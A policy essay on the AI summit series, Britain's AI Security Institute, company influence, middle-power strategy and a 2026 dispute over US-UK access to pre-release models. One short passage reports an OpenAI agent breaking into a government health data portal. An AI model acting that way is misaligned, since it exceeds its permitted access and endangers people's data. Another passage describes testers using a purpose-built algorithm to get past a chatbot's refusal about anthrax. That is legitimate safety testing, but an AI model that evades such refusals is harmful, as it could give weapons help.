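The fund awards grants to outside researchers and does not pay for AISI's tests. All of OpenAI's money would have covered only about 8% of AISI's spending for a year. The gift did not stop AISI from publishing its alarming results for OpenAI's Astra models later that year. Company money is more likely to influence which questions researchers study. As the former congressional staffer told Wei, companies can support people who already agree with them, so they do not have to change anyone's mind.

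### Which form the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that governments depend on the companies for access. Companies have delayed tests, and British ministers of both main parties have left them free to do so. The evidence that officials came to share the companies' approach is weaker but still substantial. The best example is the Seoul summit, where governments let developers set their own limits. There is little sign that the summits or the institutes served to shut out rivals.

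AISI's dependence on the companies for access does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which would require evidence that the companies used their control over access to obtain gentler findings or lobbied successfully against the British bill. This dependence helps explain why AISI still has so little power over the companies it tests, but not why Sunak founded the institute, since it resulted from the terms on which he founded it.

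Britain could still be better off with AISI even if the companies had softened its work. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for cases where an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In such cases they recommend limiting the industry's influence rather than abolishing the agency. For AISI, the obvious way to do that is to give it a legal right to test models before release.

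## Prestige for host countries and their leaders

A country has prestige on a subject when other governments treat it as important on that subject, for instance by sending their leaders to its meetings. A government cannot give itself this standing, so one that wants it needs other governments to attend its meetings.

A leader's legacy is personal, so Keir Starmer gained nothing from Sunak's, but he did inherit whatever standing the Bletchley summit had earned for Britain. Prestige also differs from material gain, since a country can attract investment and jobs without other governments respecting it more. In practice these rewards overlap, because a strong reputation in AI may help a country attract companies.

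### What Sunak stood to gain

In autumn 2023, commentators widely expected Sunak to lose office the following year, according to The Week's round-up of press opinion, *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak might see leadership on AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, and perhaps as a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill thought this could explain why Sunak rushed to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. Fear of the next generation of models would also explain the rush.

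Britain was also looking for a role after leaving the European Union. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that Britain did not want to follow the EU's rules on AI, could not shape them, and did not count as a relevant partner in Washington. The summit was meant to win Britain "a seat at the global table". Chris Smyth of The Times, quoted in The Week, thought that Sunak had three aims, only one of which had much to do with AI. The other two were to prove that Britain had recovered from its "post-Brexit meltdown" and to present himself to voters as a technologically minded leader who took difficult long-term decisions.

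The choice of venue is better evidence of a prestige motive than these guesses about Sunak's thinking. Bletchley Park housed Britain's wartime codebreakers, and many people regard it as the birthplace of modern computing. It was also small, and a host who cared only about the discussion could have hired a bigger hall, although smaller meetings can be franker.

Several of the most prestigious guests stayed away, including President Biden, Justin Trudeau of Canada, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Emmanuel Macron of France. Downing Street denied that this was a snub and pointed to the attendance of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission and the UN secretary-general. Politico reported that American and EU officials saw the summit as an "irritating distraction" from their own work on AI. The Lowy Institute article argued that Biden had effectively pre-empted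 the summit by signing an executive order on AI a couple of days before it. The article also dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as "platitudes" that added nothing to an agreement on AI ethics that 193 countries had adopted at UNESCO in 2021, but described the agreement on testing as more promising.

These criticisms suggest that Sunak gained less prestige than he might have hoped, but they do not show how much he wanted it. Gill gave him credit for trying to lead and thought people should also take him at his word, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. That is a good argument that he was not seeking votes, but a weaker one that he was not seeking a legacy, which a prime minister who expects to lose may want all the more. Gill also pointed out, however, that Sunak's legacy would suffer if he later seemed to have overreacted, so a leader who thought the danger was imaginary and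 cared only about his reputation would probably have chosen a safer subject.

Gill judged that the gamble would have succeeded if, three years later, Britain was at the forefront of an international scientific network that set the agenda on AI. By late 2026 Britain was coordinating the network of institutes, and the scientific report it had commissioned was well established, but the focus of the summits had shifted to other subjects.

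### Paris and the turn to "action"

Britain called the Bletchley meeting to agree on next steps "for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The central paragraph of the Declaration published by the UK government describes frontier risk, and the text after it sets out an agenda for addressing that risk.

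At the Seoul summit six months later, which Britain co-hosted, ministers were more specific. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described both summits as meetings about safety and welcomed the later change of subject.

The agenda changed at the Paris summit. Its statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Participants announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. It was also the first of these summits where participants discussed AI's energy use.

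In the 69-word paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", broadly the spread of false or misleading content. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Some of the new priorities suited the host. The signatories wanted a focus on open models and warned against market concentration, and both positions could help Mistral compete with much larger American firms. But many other countries that buy AI from a few American companies had reason to agree.

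JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave his first speech abroad in office at the summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump had replaced Biden. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, adding that safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He spoke instead about opportunity and warned against excessive regulation. In his best-known line, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). It would be won "by building", he continued (The Journal). He also criticised Biden as too risk-averse and mocked the speech Harris had given around the time of the Bletchley summit.

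France had chosen the summit's title and programme before Vance spoke, so his speech could not have caused the new agenda, though the French may have adjusted their plans once they knew that Trump would be president. Supporters of the speech still credited Vance with redirecting the whole international discussion. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, praised him for rejecting European-style regulation. Shivaram (2025), in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, treated the speech as part of a longer change in which the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety".

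The United States and Britain then refused to sign the statement. Reuters reported that Washington did not immediately give a reason, though Vance's remarks about regulation suggest one. Starmer's spokesperson said that Britain would keep working with France but would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. It is unclear from that answer whether Britain wanted less regulation, more in the text about national security, or something else.

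China signed France's statement, but the United States, the leading AI power, and Britain, which had started the summit series, did not. A host that wanted signatures above all else would have cut the wording until the United States accepted it. France may have misjudged the Americans, or it may have cared about the content. Britain's refusal is also hard to explain by prestige, because refusing to sign was an odd way for the founder of the series to protect its standing.

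### New Delhi and the turn to "impact"

India's summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guests included the presidents of Brazil and Switzerland and the heads of large technology companies. The White House sent Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, who rejected centralised global oversight of AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

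The declaration, reproduced in full in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is distinctly Indian in character. It opens with a Sanskrit principle, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and its seven headings are called "Chakras". Most are about development: skills, social access, science, economic growth, energy efficiency and a wider distribution of AI resources such as computing power.

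The text under the remaining heading, on secure and trusted AI, is about 100 words long. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration. One sentence resembles a sentence agreed at Bletchley in 2023, but in milder terms. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they noted that doing so for "the potential security aspects" remained "important".

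Almost any government could accept the text. The embassy's list of 89 endorsers includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. The text contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and in most sections the endorsers only "take note" of an initiative or "recognize" it.

India's summit declaration has many signatories and requires very little of them, as one would expect if the host wanted prestige. India also won over the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris. But the Trump administration disliked global governance, so India may have accepted weaker wording than it wanted in order to get the American signature.

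India's agreement with AI companies is better evidence of what the host wanted. In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits on serious risks. In New Delhi, they promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. The Indian government has obvious reasons to want both, since the country has many languages and a large workforce that AI may affect.

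Stuart Russell told Nolan that it was a good sign to have any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers thought the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Large investments were announced there, so India gained more than prestige.

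### Switzerland's case for Geneva

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits and told his hosts in Paris that Switzerland was interested in holding one. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council gave its reasons in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The government wanted to help shape the debate on AI, strengthen the country's position as a centre of research and innovation, and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights.

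Swiss officials have been fairly open about the prestige of hosting. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced the summit and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo. The city is home to many international organisations. The industry association digitalswitzerland expected the summit to strengthen "the standing of International Geneva", as it wrote in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026). Rösti told a business audience in September 2026 that Switzerland could be a little proud to follow large countries such as Britain, France and India, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

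In the same speech, however, Rösti said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. AWP's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), a news agency report, also puts the country's appeal to AI companies first and progress in international cooperation second. Rösti had reason to stress investment because he was speaking to business people, as Sunak was at London Tech Week, but he still ranked industrial policy above prestige.

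*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) gives the summit's motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and estimates that the main event will cost 6 million Swiss francs. That is less than a tenth of what AISI spends in a year. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled that their money will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results. The announcement does not explain how the government will enforce this rule.

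Switzerland also dropped the meeting of heads of state and government. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, which called winning the summit a diplomatic masterstroke, reported that this was to save money. Rösti said it was because ministers responsible for AI would have more concrete discussions. Either way, a government that wanted prestige above all would have found the money for the leaders, because their presence is the most visible sign of a host's importance.

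Swiss members of parliament have tried to put severe risks back on the summit's agenda. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that members from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. One of them, Linda de Ventura, proposed a motion with 14 co-signatories asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks. The government partly shared the concern but opposed the motion in November 2026, according to *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (Inside IT, 2026).

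Rösti prefers a joint declaration, which the United Arab Emirates could develop further in 2028. He warned in Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) that too much regulation could keep companies out of Switzerland. A treaty that began in Geneva would do far more for the city's reputation than another declaration, if other governments joined it. A failure would embarrass the host, so a cautious government might not attempt a treaty even if prestige were its main aim.

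### Did the hosts change the agenda?

| Summit | Stated priorities | Severe risk in the final text | Who signed | Who attended | US president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | A paragraph of about 180 words and an agenda | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | US vice-president, European Commission president, UN secretary-general | Biden |
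| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Mainly safety | Specific examples in the ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU signed a statement on safety science; 16 companies made commitments | Mostly by video link | Biden |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Public interest, access, work, energy | None; 69 words on trust and safety | 58 countries, including China, the EU and the African Union; not the US or Britain | US vice-president, Indian prime minister | Trump |
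| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Development, skills, access to AI resources | None; about 100 words on secure and trusted AI | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | Presidents of Brazil and Switzerland, White House science director | Trump |
| Geneva AI Summit, 2027 (planned) | Prosperity; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | Not yet agreed | Not yet known | Switzerland mainly wants ministers responsible for AI | Trump |

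The agendas fit the hosts' interests closely, which suggests that each host shaped the meeting to suit itself. But the two summits that concentrated on safety were the only two that Britain hosted or co-hosted, and both took place while Biden was president. Both the host and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, so the table cannot show which change led to the removal of severe risk from the text. Leaders may also have tired of the subject.

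Paris and New Delhi are easier to compare because Trump was president during both summits. France gave more attention to energy and market concentration, while India focused more on skills and development. Neither host got anything about severe risk into the final text. Perhaps hosts choose what a summit promotes, while American objections limit what participants can agree to say about danger. The comparison is still imperfect because India co-chaired the Paris summit.

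Models were far more capable by the time of the New Delhi summit than in 2023, yet governments had stopped mentioning severe harm in the summit texts. If fear of frontier risk had determined the agendas, governments should have expressed more concern as models improved. The institutes' own network may have taken over testing, leaving the summits free for other subjects, but it cannot negotiate a treaty and does not include China.

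Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 will be a better test, since Burnham has promised to put AI safety first. Britain and Switzerland will deal with the same American president and roughly the same AI models. If severe risk is prominent in the G20's conclusions and nearly absent from Geneva's, neither American politics nor the state of the technology will easily explain the difference. The two meetings will have different members, but the comparison will still be closer than any between the first four summits.

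### Why a summit on AI at all

Prestige may explain which governments volunteer to host, but not why anyone thought AI deserved a summit. A host gains standing only if other governments already care about the subject, so somebody must have cared about AI for another reason. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the new rules and institutes for frontier AI to governments' "profound national security concerns", especially the fear that AI would help people create cyberweapons or biological weapons. He states this in his introduction without arguing for it, and it fits the institutes better than the later summits. He also expected a summit every six to twelve months to coordinate the new system of oversight, but the gap before the Geneva summit will be 16 months.

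Other governments can care about AI because it could bring them money and power, even if they don't fear a catastrophe. France and India both drew leaders from around the world to summits whose declarations barely mentioned danger. Sunak could probably have done the same in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI famous, without being mocked for worrying about extinction. He chose to focus on the dangers even though that was harder, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

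It is a modest one, however, because the OECD, the Group of Seven and the EU were already working on AI in general. They had left a gap on the most capable models, and a government would have wanted to fill it whether it feared those models or was looking for a subject on which it could be first.

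## Rivalry between states and control over access to models

The gap Britain found in 2023 also gave it a chance to gain influence, as distinct from prestige. A state has influence when it gets other governments, or companies based in their countries, to do something they would not otherwise have done. The geopolitical reading is that states hold summits and set up institutes to gain influence over AI or to stop others from gaining it.

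A state's realistic aims depend on the AI resources it already has. A middle power has international influence but lacks the AI resources of the United States or China. It cannot make the leading models, so it may try to get a say over them by becoming very good at testing them. Britain is the clearest example. A leading power, most clearly the United States, already has the models and may use an institute to protect its lead and to judge how close its rivals are.

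### What a middle power gains from testing

Five weeks before the Bletchley summit, O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for Chatham House's magazine, urged Britain to take a problem-solving role in AI governance. By 2026 ministers had adopted a similar policy. In April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she told journalists that many countries had become interested in AISI's work after it tested Claude Mythos Preview that month. She also promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models in July, when the institutes next met, and by then the network had its first joint guidance.

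Testing AI models can give a government influence even if it has no AI law or models of its own. A tester with early access learns what a new model can do before most governments do. Governments without such a tester come to rely on its findings and copy its methods, as several national institutes have done by adopting AISI's software. Developers then have a reason to prepare for its tests, because many governments will judge a model by the results. This influence depends on the tester's continued access to new models.

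The skill is also hard to learn from a published paper. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose. The report calls AISI a model for other countries.

A safety institute is a cheap way for a middle power to gain influence. AISI's annual budget is a small fraction of what a single large training run can cost. A desire for influence therefore explains the spending at least as well as fear of a catastrophe does.

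Kendall announced her plan two and a half years after Sunak founded AISI and presented it as a response to the interest that AISI's results had attracted. The plan is therefore good evidence of why Britain kept funding the institute, but weak evidence of why Sunak wanted one. By October 2026, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) concluded that other middle powers increasingly saw a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

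### The honest broker and the Manchester Compact

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that he modelled his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into practice for itself.

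In November he gave the plan a name. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 leaders' summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street listed four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
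- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI has a part in almost all of this plan. Burnham asked it to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, and he offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. If the plan worked, a British institute would help write the standards and help others apply them, which would give Britain a good deal of influence over models built in California.

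enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, cites a person familiar with the work who thought the plan's success would be an enormous victory for the middle powers. It also reports that Kendall recalled the government discussing, before Burnham took office, whether to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. The idea therefore predates the cyberattack and the AISI letter that alarmed Burnham in November, although Kendall's colleagues may have had worries of their own.

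Burnham himself gave frontier-risk reasons. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he relied on AISI's letter, which warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But he hopes to sign the compact in November 2027, and he told MPs that waiting until then to agree on safeguards would be too late. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, told Politico that he expected detailed talks only in 2027. Burnham does not control the G20's calendar, and Britain planned to start private talks in Miami. Still, a government that took its own warning literally would probably also look for a quicker route.

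The United States also opposes the plan. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Trump has since dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Krasodomski (2026) argues in the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of the United States and China.

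Politico reports that some British officials want to start with technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves, and to seek a formal agreement on regulation later, because Washington, Beijing or both would probably resist one. This is realistic. It also means that Britain is most likely to achieve the first stage, which gives its testers the largest role and requires the fewest concessions from the companies.

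Britain's claim to be an honest broker is open to doubt. In his UN speech Burnham described AISI as working side by side with the United States, and the newspaper's headline was about a new partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure. China does not belong to the network of institutes that Britain coordinates. A broker need not be neutral, and being close to the stronger party may make it easier to persuade that party, but the other party has to believe that the broker will sometimes take its side. A Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

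Some of what looks like British strategy comes from outside the government. On 4 December King Charles received executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles named after Dumfries House, where they had first met in September. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) presents the event as part of an effort by Britain to put itself at the centre of the debate, though it cannot match American or Chinese computing power. But an official told Politico that the king himself provided most of the impetus. Allison had such cases in mind when he warned against treating a country as one player with one plan.

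An agreement on AI safety between the United States and China that left Britain out would test Britain's motives more clearly. Ministers would welcome it if they mainly feared the technology, but would regret that AISI had no part in it if they mainly wanted influence.

### American announcements around Bletchley

The United States had less reason to want a summit, because American companies built most of the models under discussion. The Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that the United Nations launched an advisory body on AI a few days before Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, and that Sunak's Bletchley summit opened two days after the order. The American government announced its own safety institute in the same week as the summit.

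The Lowy Institute complained that Biden had pre-empted the summit. This fits the geopolitical interpretation, in which the US government did not want another country to write the rules for American companies and so made sure it had rules of its own.

The timing alone cannot prove that Washington wanted to spoil Sunak's summit. An order that gives work to many agencies takes months to prepare, and officials often use a large meeting as a deadline, so the summit may only have hurried the order along. The order's content is better evidence. It required developers to share safety results with the American government, while Britain had only the companies' promises. The summit therefore did not threaten American control over American companies, and Washington had little need to undermine it.

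According to the Atlantic Council article, the two governments also signed agreements on shared safety standards, and the American standards agency would work with Britain's taskforce. An ally can use such agreements to shape the standards, but a government that simply wanted to keep Britain out of AI safety would not have signed them.

The Americans did not insist on keeping China at a distance either. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that nations should look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously". According to the article, China's vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. China was not part of the testing agreement, but it may have been more involved in the summit than the published lists of participants suggested.

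### Testing a rival's models

The American institute's work became more openly competitive in June 2025, when the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that the institute's new tasks included evaluating both American and "adversary" AI systems, investigating the risks of adopting foreign ones, and assessing the state of international competition. The article also cites a Wired report that managers had encouraged staff earlier that year to test tools that could "expand America's global AI position".

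CAISI has since published comparisons of Chinese and American models. In the first, from September 2025, it judged the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek to be less capable and less secure than the leading American ones.

A government can test many Chinese models without asking their developers for access, because the weights are public. An evaluator can download a model, run it on its own computers, and give it the same tasks as an American model. CAISI therefore depends less on voluntary access to test a rival's models than to test those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

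A fair comparison is difficult. Unless testers work equally hard on each model, the less familiar one will seem weaker than it is. Security is even harder to compare fairly, because a downloaded model lacks the filters and monitoring that a company can add when it runs the model itself. If testers compare the two models as supplied, the American product may look safer partly because of how its maker sells it. That result is useful to a business choosing between products, but it is weaker evidence of which laboratory trained its model more carefully.

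Readers also have a reason to check CAISI's work because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American exports. A finding that Chinese models are unsafe helps American companies sell theirs. Other institutes could download the same models and repeat the tests, which is seldom possible with a model that only its maker can run.

A government could also study a rival's models because it fears frontier risk. A model that helps people make weapons is dangerous wherever it comes from, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An institute mainly worried about this would concentrate on dangerous abilities and publish its findings on American models in as much detail as its findings on rival ones. An institute mainly interested in rivalry would also measure cost, popularity and political bias, which affect competition for customers but have little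 to do with catastrophe. CAISI's instruction to assess international competition belongs with the work on rivalry.

CAISI's small budget is the best argument against overstating its role in the rivalry with China. The Associated Press notes that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a leading national priority, yet CAISI has only a fraction of AISI's money. Either the administration does not consider the institute important to that race, or intelligence and defence agencies do most of the work.

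### The dispute over access in 2026

Both versions of the geopolitical reading fit an episode in September 2026, when the United States appears to have interfered with Britain's access to a new model. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. ITPro reported that Britain's AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time, while similar American bodies had access. According to enikos.gr, Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The US government therefore seems to have had some say from the start over who could use the model.

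AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was still getting other models early, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the Financial Times, cited by ITPro, reported that British officials privately suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

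On 24 September, two days after Burnham offered the UN an honest broker, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The companies could either refuse AISI, one of the world's best-funded testers, or annoy the White House.

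A senior American official gave two reasons: the companies were American, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official also said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But in Bloomberg's account, published in Business Standard, the government wanted to ensure that the models themselves were secure.

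Repairing American networks first and securing the model are different precautions. A model that can break into computer networks endangers anyone who has not yet fixed the weaknesses it can find, so a government might want to use it on its own networks before others have it. Securing the model would mean checking its safeguards or making sure that nobody could steal it. The first precaution explains why allies had to wait, but the second explains it only if AISI might leak the model or if the model was not yet fit for anyone to use.

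Recent events made both concerns plausible. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that only the day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June.

The claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to accept as it stands. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, and Mythos Preview in April. The official's words could still be true if American agencies had always tested first and had usually finished quickly, in which case only the length of Britain's wait had changed. Bloomberg, however, called the request a change of policy, and added that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

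The British government did not complain in public. Officials played down the effect, and the government said in a statement that Britain was "a world leader in AI security" and worked closely with Washington and the companies. The closest the statement came to an argument was the line that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Meanwhile, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, lobbied the Americans.

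On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Developers could again give AISI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's story, so his statement did not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Firmer evidence that access had returned came later in the year, when AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

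Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, since the Telegraph's report came 40 days after the model's release.

### How the two versions fare

The dispute shows that AISI depends on the American government as well as the companies for access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic control their models, but for several weeks the White House strongly influenced whether a British tester could see them. A British law would only partly solve this, because Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain but could not bind the American government.

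Britain avoided a public quarrel, bargained in private and started talking about its own technology, as a middle power with few alternatives would. LBC reported that Narayan would use his October speech to argue that Britain needs to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

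Britain's insistence on its own access to the models is slightly better explained by a desire for influence than by concern about frontier risk alone. A government concerned only with frontier risk would also have wanted to regain access, though it could perhaps have settled for reading the American test results. One that relies on its testers for influence needs them to run the tests themselves. But the American institute had an eighth of AISI's budget, so relying on its results would have been a poor substitute for safety purposes too.

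The coalition of middle powers played no visible part in restoring Britain's access to models. Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at King Charles's September meeting, while press reports gave Narayan the credit. Britain seems to have regained its access through its old relationship with Washington, rather than through any influence AISI has won it among countries such as France, Germany and Canada.

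The leading-power version explains why the request was made better than it explains why AISI was the target. AISI does not build models, and no British company could overtake OpenAI by using AISI's test reports. Holding a model back from AISI therefore does little to protect an American commercial lead. It does more to strengthen American control, because an ally that has lost access once will be careful about offending Washington. It could also keep a valuable tool for finding network weaknesses in American hands for longer.

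There is also a safety argument for the request. AISI sometimes tests models with their safeguards switched off, and a stolen copy of such a version would be more dangerous than the product on sale. The facts below would help distinguish such caution from a wish for control. The predictions are inferences from the two motives.

| Fact | If Washington wanted to secure American systems first | If Washington wanted control over allies' access | What is known |
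|---|---|---|---|
| When the hold ends | When the review and the most urgent repairs are complete | When an ally makes a concession or the pressure becomes awkward | Press reports credit British lobbying and mention no completed review |
| Who has to wait | Anyone not needed for testing or repairs, including most American companies | Foreigners, whatever their role in security | Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations |
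| What allies get while they wait | Warnings and fixes for weaknesses in software they also use | Little, or only what suits Washington | Not public |
| Which models the rule covers | Those with dangerous abilities, above all in hacking | Any new American frontier model | The official said every new frontier model |
| Terms on which access returns | Tighter security at AISI | Political or commercial favours | Not public |

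The end of the hold is the most useful of these. If American agencies had completed their review by 11 October, the reversal was what a cautious government had promised. If they had not, lobbying moved the White House from a position it had justified on security grounds, and the security concern was either weaker than the official claimed or mixed with other concerns. Accounts of Narayan's lobbying suggest the second possibility, but he had reason to present the result as his own achievement.

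A weakness in a common operating system exposes British hospitals as much as American ones. A government that feared attacks would therefore get some protection from letting a trusted ally use the model to look for weaknesses at the same time. Keeping the model at home makes sense as a short head start for American defenders, but each further week leaves the ally's networks, and the American companies that depend on them, exposed for longer.

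The White House was also changing its policy more broadly at the time. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the administration was growing more worried about frontier risk, it might well have decided that it wanted AISI's help, and concern about security could then explain both the request and its reversal.

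## The removal of "safety" from the British and American institutes' names

Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. The new names are evidence that the two governments had stopped caring about severe harm only if something else changed too, such as the testers' duties, leadership, budget or public statements. Britain's institute hardly changed in these respects. The American one changed a good deal, but mostly a year after the renaming.

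### Britain keeps the testers and drops bias

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute a few days after JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. According to the science department's announcement, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

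In October 2023, Sunak had promised that the institute would look at everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Kyle narrowed that mandate, but he probably removed less work than the wording suggests, since Araujo and colleagues had found in 2024 that the institute already concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. His decision was a further defeat for the unions and campaigners who had written to Sunak before Bletchley about unfair loan decisions and predictive policing.

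The choice of subjects looks like a concession to Washington. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute four months later, he complained about "censorship", which Trump's allies often alleged in official work on bias and misinformation. A minister who feared frontier risk had good reason to give up these subjects if that kept American officials and companies cooperating with the testers, but so did one who only wanted to please the White House.

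Security usually means protection from somebody who intends harm, such as a hostile state or a criminal gang. A model that escapes human control because of a fault in its training does not fit this meaning so easily. Ministers did not take the new name so literally as to cut AISI's research on loss of control. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after the name change, and in 2026 it raised the danger with Andy Burnham.

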